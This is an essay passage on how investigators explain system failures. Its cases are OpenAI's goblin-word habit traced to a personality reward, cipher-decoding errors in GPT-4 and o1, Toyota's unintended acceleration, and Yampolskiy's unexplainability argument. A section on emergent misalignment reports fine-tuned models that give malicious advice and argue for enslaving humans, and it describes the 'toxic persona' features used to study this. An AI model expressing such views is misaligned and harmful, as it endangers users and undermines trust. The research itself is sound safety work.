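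A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to another investigation, which found that the goblins were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions included the request to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but accounted for 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI reasoned that the models weren't just following an internet trend, because a trend would have spread more evenly.

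This was a large step towards knowing which inputs produce goblins, but it was a correlation. Users chose the personality themselves, and people who choose "Nerdy" may well talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI also thought the instructions only partly explained the quirkiness. A request for playful language doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins rather than, say, pirates, or why the mentions increased from one release to the next.

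That growth made OpenAI suspect the training, which included reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

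OpenAI now had a mechanism for the growth under the Nerdy personality. Answers with goblins scored higher, so training made the model produce more of them. Comparing answers to the same task was a sensible control, because goblins might have come up in tasks where every answer scored well, but it still showed only a correlation. The answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been for that playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't report doing so.

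This may not matter much for the growth of the habit, since training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common. But the audit doesn't explain why a signal meant to encourage a nerdy style favoured goblins. The 76.2% also doesn't measure how large the advantage was, because it is a share of datasets.

The reward didn't directly explain the remaining third of the mentions either. They came from responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion, though mentions without the instructions started from a lower level. From this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

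The comparison avoids the problem of users choosing their own personality, and it shows that the model would mention goblins even when it wasn't asked to be nerdy. But it varied the instructions and not the reward, so something else in the training could have raised both rates. A direct test would be to train a second copy of the model the same way but without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI reports no such experiment, perhaps because training a large model twice is expensive.

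OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop. After reinforcement learning, the model mentions goblins in more of its answers. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen answers, and this strengthens the habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", so the habit could have spread this way. But the data would have contained these examples whatever had first made the earlier models talk about goblins, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the loop added.

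In mid-March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This intervention is evidence against users' interests as the cause, since the same people should have kept getting goblins under another personality. It is much weaker evidence about the reward, because withdrawing a set of instructions doesn't change what a model has already learned.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. If the personality's instructions alone had caused the habit, the mentions should have decreased. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the increase fits the idea that the habit had spread through training. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to limit mentions of goblins, which could work whatever the cause of the habit.

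OpenAI has also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. If later models stop mentioning goblins, that will be poor evidence for the reward explanation, because the company made both changes together and the filtering alone would probably make such mentions rarer, whatever their cause.

All of this is OpenAI's own account. Press reports such as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* repeat it without adding independent evidence, and outsiders lack the reward scores and training data needed to check it. Even so, OpenAI found where the goblins were most common and identified a plausible cause that it could remove. The account is weakest on why the reward favored goblins, which nobody has explained publicly, and on how they spread beyond the Nerdy personality, for which the evidence is suggestive.

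### Predicting failures in advance

OpenAI looked for a cause after it had seen the goblins, and an investigator with enough data can usually find something that fits. A mechanism is more convincing if people can use it to predict failures nobody has seen yet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in text from the internet, and the researchers asked what mistakes this training should cause in tasks unrelated to predicting words.

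The running example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Moving each letter back by the same number of places decodes the message. Only one answer is right, so it shouldn't matter whether that answer is a likely sentence.

McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to argue that it would matter. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

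P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so P(output) makes no difference. A trained model's estimates are imperfect, and it gives some wrong answers a fit above zero. One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model gives the correct ending, "owl", a fit of 0.9 and gives "own" a fit of 0.1. If "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" in that sentence, the model will rate "own" about 111 times as probable overall.

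The researchers claimed only that a model's mistakes should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it. They predicted that models would decode likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. They also predicted that models would do better with ciphers that are common online, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the fit less accurately.

The most common shift ciphers in C4, a large collection of web text, use shifts of 1 (the obvious first example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used), and 13 (which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half of the sentences right with each of the three common shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Difficulty can't account for this, since a shift of 2 is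 hardly more difficult than a shift of 3.

GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely sentence. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site. When the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order, it decoded 13%.

An explanation should also account for the cases that don't fail. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order in web text. For lists of numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. If GPT-4 had been bad at working backwards in general, it should have done worse on descending order too.

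The researchers changed one word in ordinary sentences to an unlikely one with similar spelling, so that "their names were changed" became "their names were chanted". Their most specific prediction was that the models would wrongly restore the likely word, and both models did this more often than they gave the right answer. The test is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the original and altered versions differ in little except how likely the right answer is.

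When GPT-4 could barely decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. With a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula accounts for this too, because when every answer fits the message about equally badly, the most likely text scores highest.

Some results didn't fit. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training data might contain a different mix of documents. GPT-4 also turned "this decision" into "this decryption", a less likely phrase, which they attributed to the instructions, since these mentioned ciphers. When they later tested five models, Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts too, though its accuracy still jumped at 13.

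The evidence about unlikely answers is stronger than the evidence about rare tasks. The researchers could change the sentences, but they couldn't change how often GPT-4 had seen each cipher in training, for example by training a copy on extra messages with a shift of 2. The link between frequency and accuracy is therefore a correlation, although the low score between two high ones makes it persuasive.

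The explanation also has a large gap by the standard of Machamer and colleagues, because it starts from what training optimises the model to do and leaves out what happens inside the network. McCoy and colleagues could predict which messages GPT-4 would get wrong without knowing how it got them wrong. Such predictions may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust the model with a task.

### The same prediction on reasoning models

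If the explanation is right, making the model's estimates of the fit more accurate should reduce the errors. One way to attempt this is to have the model write out its steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on single words encoded with a shift cipher. The model scored zero with most shifts when asked only for the answer, but averaged 32% when asked to decode one letter at a time. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the reasoning that the cipher requires.

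Writing out the steps helped, but accuracy still varied from 26% to 70% depending on the likelihood of the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues also found an influence that the original explanation had left out. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered for shifts between 20 and 25. GPT-4 was apparently taking the shorter way round the alphabet, since going forward one letter undoes a shift of 25. For a shift of *k*, the number of steps is then the smaller of *k* and 26 − *k*, and each step can introduce an error. A shift of 13 takes the most steps, yet accuracy jumped there, as one would expect if GPT-4 had partly memorised the most common shift cipher.

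In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it trained specifically to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model decoded 47% of the least likely sentences and 92% of the most likely ones, but the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared.

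The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a gap, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were less likely, it was better with a shift of 13 than with 12. It also used more "thinking tokens" (the pieces of text it produces while working towards an answer) on some of the rare tasks. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

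Researchers who find no effect in accuracy, then try harder tasks, then compare token counts, risk ending up with an explanation that no result would count against. McCoy and colleagues reduce this risk by reporting where they found no effect. For three of the five pairs of tasks, o1 used almost the same number of tokens on the common and rare versions.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating task instructions and reports that it helps most with uncommon shifts. This fits the prediction, but the suggested reason is different: the instructions may help a model handle shifts that run past the end of the alphabet. With a shift of 10, the method clearly helped Llama 3.1 405B but made GPT-4o worse. The paper attributes this to greater sensitivity to prompt wording at that shift, which labels the result more than it explains it.

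Rare words don't always lower a language model's accuracy. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures how word frequency affects language models' performance on grammar tests. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On a set of causative sentences, the average was 73.8% with common words and 74.1% with the rarest. "Rare things are harder" is therefore too vague to explain a failure unless we specify which tasks it applies to.

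GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, though Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of how such models reason as far from settled. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some enciphered messages are harder for language models to decode than others. Researchers can't test that claim on a model that decodes every message correctly, so they would have to use tasks where the model still makes mistakes. A model that writes and runs a short decoding program may avoid the problem altogether, because the program doesn't use probabilities.

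Even a well-supported mechanism doesn't automatically explain a particular error. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", so its only mistake was to replace a meaningless string with an English word. *CipherBank* (2025), which tests models on harder ciphers, reports many errors in people's names, which are also difficult to guess from context. "Ranker" looks like a likely word displacing an unlikely one, but GPT-4o may have gotten a few letters wrong and produced a real word by chance. One test would be to give it several hundred meaningless strings, half of them one or two letters away from an English word and half not close to any, and compare the error rates.

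## Whether every unexplained failure is a case of a known mechanism

A colleague of the engineer in the braking case tells her not to worry about mysteries. Odd failures nearly always turn out to have ordinary causes, he says, so this one probably has one too. Many engineers reason this way, and it is usually a sensible bet. Written out, the argument is:

1. Every failure of a computer system has a physical and computational cause.
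2. People have traced most past failures that seemed strange to known kinds of cause.
3. So an unexplained failure is probably another case of a known kind of cause.

The conclusion is qualified with "probably", so a single counterexample wouldn't refute it. The engineer needs to know how probable it is, and how far to lower that probability after she has looked for an ordinary cause and failed to find one.

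### A complete record of the computation

Hardly anyone would deny that every failure has a cause. A particle from space flipping a bit in the car's memory, for example, is a physical event with physical effects. But a mechanism that nobody has described would also be physical and computational. The first premise rules out only failures with no cause at all, so the case for a *known* cause has to come from the track record.

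A computer's failure can remain unexplained even though, in principle, one can record everything the computer does, which some people think makes computers a special case. Suppose the car's perception model does ten billion multiplications for each camera image, and the engineer has saved every one from the moment the phantom object appeared. She could check them all, find them all correct, and still not know whether the model had responded to the shadow or to the fresh tar, or whether it would do the same tomorrow. The record lists what happened at each step, but she wants to know what would have happened if the scene had been different.

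The colleague can reply that the record lets her find the cause. With the saved image and the frozen weights, she can run the model again, changing one thing at a time to see when the phantom object disappears. Nobody could do that with United 585, so a permanently unexplained failure is less likely in a learned system than in a wrecked aircraft. But this method works only if she saved the image and thinks of the right change to make, and the mechanism she finds may not be one that people already knew.

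### How good the track record is

The track record of explaining strange failures probably looks better than it is, because people mostly hear about investigations that succeeded. Investigators explained a large part of the sudden dive of Qantas flight 72, Tesla's false collision warnings and the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, all of which had seemed strange. OpenAI published its account of the goblins after tracing them to a reward signal, and it would have had much less reason to write about them if it had given up.

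Selective publication can make solved failures look much more common than they are. Suppose a company has 100 strange failures and solves 60 of them. It publishes half of the solved cases and one in twenty of the unsolved ones. Readers see 30 solved cases and two unsolved ones, so they may think the company solves 94% of its strange failures.

Even a complete list of the solved cases would be a poor guide to the rest. Investigators start with causes they know, so they tend to solve the failures with familiar causes first. Suppose 60 of 100 failures have been solved, and 57 of those had known kinds of cause. We can't infer that about 95% of the other 40 do too.

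Calling a cause "known" also involves some hindsight. The crash of United 585 now looks like a fairly ordinary mechanical failure, but its first investigators didn't know that the rudder valve could jam in that way. A fair count of failures with known mechanisms would include only those whose mechanism engineers knew on the day of the failure, and it would be lower than the figure people usually have in mind.

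The colleague has a good answer to the worry about publication bias. Air accident investigators publish their reports whether or not they find a cause, and the NTSB has rarely failed to find one. Publication bias also hides some solved failures, because people rarely write articles about an odd failure that took an hour to solve.

Both points support his argument, but the NTSB's record concerns aircraft with conventional software or none, and it shows how often investigators found a probable cause, not how often they already knew the mechanism. Nobody has a comparable count for learned systems. The second premise is probably true of them too, but a figure such as 95% would be a guess.

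### Causes nobody has thought of

If the engineer rules out two of her three candidate explanations for the braking, she has good reason to accept the third only if her list is likely to include the true cause.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when a theory nobody had yet thought of fitted the evidence just as well. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parents and children might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material. Similarly, the explanations compared in the original investigation of United 585 didn't include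 the jam that the NTSB later blamed.

A defender of the track record can reply that cars differ from heredity. Stanford is mainly concerned with theories about things scientists couldn't observe at the time, whereas people designed the car and can list its parts and connections. An engineer can therefore find the component that failed without first thinking of the mechanism behind the failure. If the car's object list was wrong, for example, the fault began in perception or earlier, whatever caused it.

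This works well down to the level of components. It works less well inside the perception model, because nobody designed the features the model uses and no list of them exists. Stanford's problem therefore becomes more serious as the engineer gets closer to the weights.

The defender can also say that a cause nobody thought of is usually an unfamiliar variety of a familiar kind. The 737's valve jammed, for example, and engineers have always known that valves jam. But this standard for knowing a cause is too loose, because it implies that engineers knew the cause of the crash before they investigated it.

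### How broad a mechanism may be

Whether a mechanism counts as known depends on how broadly we describe it. "The model generalised badly from its training" covers the phantom object, the dogs mistaken for wolves and almost any other wrong output from a working model. If that counts as a known mechanism, the argument's conclusion is nearly true by definition, and an engineer learns as little from it as from the label "distribution shift".

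A very narrow description has the opposite effect. Perhaps this model reports an object when the shadow of a triangular sign falls across fresh tar less than two hours before sunset. Nobody has probably described that mechanism, so the failure would count as new, but so would any other failure described in enough detail.

A reasonable middle course is to ask whether engineers could have used the description before the failure to work out roughly which inputs to worry about and which repairs to try. If so, the failure is a new case of an old mechanism. If only a description written afterwards would have helped them do this, the mechanism is new, even if all its parts are familiar. The shadow explanation would count as old, because engineers already knew that image models can respond to patterns that merely resemble an object, and that training on more images with those patterns may help. The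 answer will sometimes be a matter of degree, but it no longer depends on which wording someone prefers.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a failure that tests this distinction. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice and spoke in favour of enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

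None of the known mechanisms that might have explained the effect fitted it well. A model can repeat what it has practised, which would account for more insecure code but not for talk of enslaving people. Fine-tuning of any kind can damage what a model learned earlier, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is especially informative because the model also learned to write insecure code but stayed well behaved otherwise.

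The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* mentions another candidate explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", meaning the effect of training a model to avoid harmful answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion can't be the whole explanation if the effect is about as strong in a model with little safety alignment to erode. Safety training may still offer some protection, because when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, the version without safety training was affected more.

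The models also hadn't simply become willing to help with any request. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) fine-tuned an open model on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test with harmful requests showed no strong effect. In early 2025, then, emergent misalignment was close to an anomaly, since "bad generalisation" fit the evidence only because it is broad enough to fit almost any evidence.

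Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Of the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

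Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over insecure code, so fine-tuning on the insecure examples strengthens the villain because that lowers the loss. The villain has opinions on other subjects too, and the model starts to express them. This would also explain why the educational examples were harmless, since a good teacher might write the same code.

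The evidence for this is stronger than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. They could also use the feature as a warning sign. When they mixed good and bad training examples, it became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, but their tests of the model's answers found no misalignment until 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on four open models. After training on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising could cause misalignment,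 and the features that had risen most in training were no more likely to cause it than the others.

They also searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona explanation doesn't obviously predict this difference, because the stories should have caused misalignment too if a villainous character were all that mattered. Perhaps the villain has to appear in the role of the assistant, but the difference might also come from the style of machine-written text.

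Li and colleagues reject the persona account and argue that emergent misalignment is "expected generalization". They used the original model's internal representations to measure the distance between each test question and the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, models tended to give more malicious answers to questions closer to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that maliciousness always fell as distance grew. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent relationship between the two. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

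These results make the failure less strange, but "expected" seems too strong. The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer gave the best result. Distance also stopped being useful when the researchers added a few random characters to the end of a question, although this could change the answers considerably. And while distance gives some indication of where the model will misbehave, it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce malicious answers rather than, for example, careless ones.

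Li and colleagues' result that is hardest to reconcile with a single persona mechanism comes from an open model called Olmo. They fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and identified in each the direction of internal activity associated with misaligned answers. Removing the medical copy's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code copy's direction from the medical copy raised its misalignment to 15.3%. If both copies had gone wrong in the same way, removing the code copy's direction should have reduced the medical copy's misalignment at least a little.

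Other evidence suggests a shared mechanism, though in a narrower range of cases. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the output of a copy's top five heads with that of the original model, misalignment fell from 39% to 23% for medical advice, 51% to 13% for financial advice and 42% to 11% for sports advice. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine questions. All three datasets consisted of advice, so insecure code could still work differently.

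Some apparent features of the phenomenon may be accidents of the data. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with 35 short steps of training on good examples. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. They used a different model and different data, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it makes the repair less certain.

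Judged by what engineers could have done beforehand, emergent misalignment was a new mechanism made of familiar parts, and possibly more than one. Li and colleagues are right that it is a kind of generalisation from training data. But before 2025, no description on anyone's list of mechanisms would have led an engineer to check whether a model trained on insecure code would advocate enslaving people, or to expect that calling the code educational would prevent it. The persona account would have given an engineer reason to do both, even if it is incomplete. Emergent misalignment therefore counts against the colleague's argument, though only as one case. It also shows that a failure can fit no known mechanism and still be explained, at least in part, by ordinary research within months.

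### What an empty search shows

The colleague's argument leaves out how thoroughly anyone has searched for a cause. Suppose the engineer starts out 95% sure that the braking had a known kind of cause. She then runs a search that would find a known cause 80% of the time and could never find a new one. If the search finds nothing, she should now be about 79% sure.

Before the search, the odds in favour of a known cause were 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. An empty search has a probability of 0.2 if the cause is known and 1 if it is new, so it divides the odds by five, to 3.8 to 1. The probability of a known cause is then 79%. A second independent search that finds nothing lowers it to 43%, and a third to 13%. After three empty searches, she should think the cause is probably new.

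This seems too quick, because the calculation assumes that a search could find every known cause. Many known causes leave no trace, such as a flipped bit that disappears on restart or a phantom object in a list that the car has since overwritten. Suppose 30% of known causes are like this, and each search finds 80% of the others. If the failure has a known cause, the probability that a first search finds nothing is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability that *n* searches all find nothing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ.

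| Empty searches | Probability of a known cause if every known cause leaves a trace | Probability if 30% leave none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 79% | 89% |
| 2 | 43% | 86% |
| 3 | 13% | 85% |

In the last column, the probability hardly falls after the first search, and it would never drop below 85% however many more she made. Searching can only rule out causes that leave a trace, and the first search rules out most of those. Her searches have mainly shown that the cause is probably unrecoverable. After three of them, there is an 84% chance that the failure had a known cause that left no trace, a 15% chance that the cause was new, and less than a 2% chance that she overlooked a known cause she could have found.

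The searches also have to be independent. If three engineers read the same log with the same list of possible causes in mind, they have in effect done one search. A cause that all of them would overlook affects the arithmetic in the same way as a cause that leaves no trace, but someone who searches differently might still find it.

The figures here are invented, and in practice the 30% is the hardest to estimate. One way is to put known faults into a test car, let it fail, and see how many of them an engineer can find from the logs. If she finds only half, then finding nothing in the same kind of logs after an unexplained failure is weak evidence that no known fault caused it.

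If known causes often leave no trace, failing to find one doesn't show that the mechanism is new. The engineer needs evidence that conflicts with the known causes, including those that leave no trace. Betley and colleagues had such evidence, because their control experiments gave results that the familiar explanations didn't predict.

### Toyota's unintended acceleration

NASA once carried out a large search for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars and did not find one, and people disagreed about what this showed. In the 2000s, many American drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. Toyota had begun replacing the mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls engine power, with sensors, wiring and conventional software, none of which was learned. NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible.

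NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes the search for a cause of unintended acceleration in Toyota's vehicles. From 2000 to 2010 NHTSA received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. NASA concentrated on the 2005 Camry. Its engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software. They also tested six cars bought from people who had complained, exposing the cars to strong electromagnetic interference and taking some of their parts apart. They rejected a theory that solar activity had disturbed the magnetic sensors, partly because many of the incidents happened in cars without such sensors.

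The engineers never found a car that reproduced the large throttle openings drivers had described. They identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without storing a fault code. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, with precisely the right resistances and timing. The other required a malfunction in the main processor's software that the monitoring system did not detect.

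The unsuccessful search is much better evidence against the pedal faults than against the software. The first of the two pedal faults would usually have stored a code, so if it had been common, Toyota's warranty records should have contained many such codes, but they didn't. NASA did find one pedal short-circuited by a tin whisker, a hair of metal that can grow from tin plating, so the fault was physically possible. But the lack of codes counts against it as an explanation for thousands of complaints.

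A software malfunction of the kind NASA considered would, by definition, leave no diagnostic code. The cars could not record the state of the software before an incident, and the 2005 Camry's data recorder stored nothing from before a crash. NASA could therefore look for errors in the program but not for signs that one had occurred on the road. It also couldn't monitor what happened inside the engine computer during tests, and it excluded faults related to timing margins from the study.

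Suppose half of the possible electronic causes would have left nothing for NASA to find, and NASA would have found 80% of the others. If the electronics were to blame, the probability that NASA would find nothing is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who initially put the chance of an electronic cause at 30% should therefore lower it only to about 20% after the search found nothing.

NASA didn't find the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but it wrote that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the U.S. transportation secretary, was less careful. When his department announced the results in February 2011, he said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." IEEE Spectrum cites a newspaper report that he added "Period" to this statement.

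LaHood had evidence beyond the failure to find an electronic cause. Investigators had found two mechanical defects, pedals that stuck and pedals that floor mats could trap, and crash data suggested that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Complaints had also risen with publicity, whereas NASA saw no general rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. This evidence supported the other explanations and so made an electronic cause less likely, but it didn't justify the conclusion that there was "no electronic-based cause".

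In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* found the company liable for a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who, like NASA, had studied the source code, testified for the plaintiffs that a single corrupted bit could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the safety features wouldn't reliably prevent this. He also testified that the main processor lacked the error-correcting memory that NASA had listed among its protections. If he was right, NASA had overestimated how well the car was protected against one of the faults it was looking for.

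Toyota denied that its software was at fault. Barr's evidence showed how the software could have caused the crash, but not that it did, and a flipped bit would have left no trace in the wreck. The jury only had to decide which account was more probable. The exact cause of the crash most likely cannot be determined.

Trapped pedals, misplaced feet, tin whiskers and corrupted memory were all known mechanisms, and the two sides disagreed about which of them had caused the failures. An engineer who had ruled them all out for a particular car would have had some reason to suspect a new mechanism, but NASA hadn't ruled out even the electronic ones.

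## Whether some failures resist explanation in principle

A thorough search like NASA's can make a known cause less likely, but it can't show that a failure is inexplicable, meaning that people couldn't explain it even with all the evidence. Only an argument about the limits of explanation could show that, and Yampolskiy (2019) offers the most direct one in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*.

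### Accurate, complete and comprehensible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes two claims about advanced AI systems. Unexplainability is the impossibility of giving an explanation of certain decisions that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility is the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

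1. A decision by a large neural network depends on billions of contributing factors.
2. An explanation that leaves out some of these factors isn't fully accurate.
3. An explanation that includes all of them is in effect a copy of the network, which nobody can understand.
4. So no explanation of such a decision is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

His example is a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. It could explain a rejection by naming the one or two facts that mattered most. But he says the other 98 also contributed, and that the decision might have been different if the network had used only the top two.

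The second premise is mistaken because an explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate. Suppose the network rejects an applicant who earns £30,000, but would have accepted her at £35,000 with everything else unchanged. That statement leaves out 99 of the hundred facts and is still true. Anyone with access to the network can check it by running the application at both incomes. The statement doesn't imply that the network used only income, because it holds the other facts fixed at this applicant's values.

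Explaining a single failure usually requires this kind of statement. The engineer in the braking case wants to know why the car braked when it should have driven on, so she needs to find the factors that made the difference. Yampolskiy writes that accurate explanations are necessary for understanding an AI system's failures and reducing future accidents. That claim is right if "accurate" means true, but not if it also means complete. After Qantas flight 72, for example, Airbus could correct its software without knowing how the measuring unit had mislabelled its data.

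A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that some decisions may have no short list of decisive factors. Perhaps ten thousand small influences added up, and changing any hundred of them would not have changed the result. But many small influences can still have a simple description, and wherever they do, the third premise is false. A physicist, for example, can explain why a tyre burst from its pressure, without tracking each molecule of air.

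Yampolskiy argues that an explanation won't always exist. He says it has to be simpler than the whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision, and he compares this to lossless file compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten them all, and none can shorten more than about one in 500 by ten bits or more.

However, this argument counts all possible strings, almost all of which look random. A network that recognises new photographs can't be like a random string in every respect, because it must have picked up some of the regularities in photographs. The counting argument also doesn't show how much of the network is relevant to one decision. Perhaps some decisions are incompressible in this sense, but the argument can't identify any of them.

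Yampolskiy also argues from mathematical proof. He considers the ideal explanation of a decision to be a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a proof that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in 12 moves would explain a chess program's decision to sacrifice it. Some proofs are too long for anyone to read and check. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also shows that some true statements about the natural numbers have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy grants that this correspondence need not preserve what a decision was about.

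The appeal to Gödel's theorem works especially badly for failures. People investigating a failure want to know why the system produced the wrong output. They don't want a proof that the decision was right, which is impossible if it was wrong. The computation was finite, so its record is always a proof, in the logician's sense, that the system produced that output. Investigators may not be able to learn why from the record, but Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

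Yampolskiy writes mainly about superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted domains, and he accepts that people can explain simple, narrow systems such as one that plays noughts and crosses. If a future system reasons in ways that no human can follow, people might also be unable to see where its reasoning went wrong. Nothing said here rules out this form of cognitive closure. But Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, and his own chess example seems to be both.

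### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

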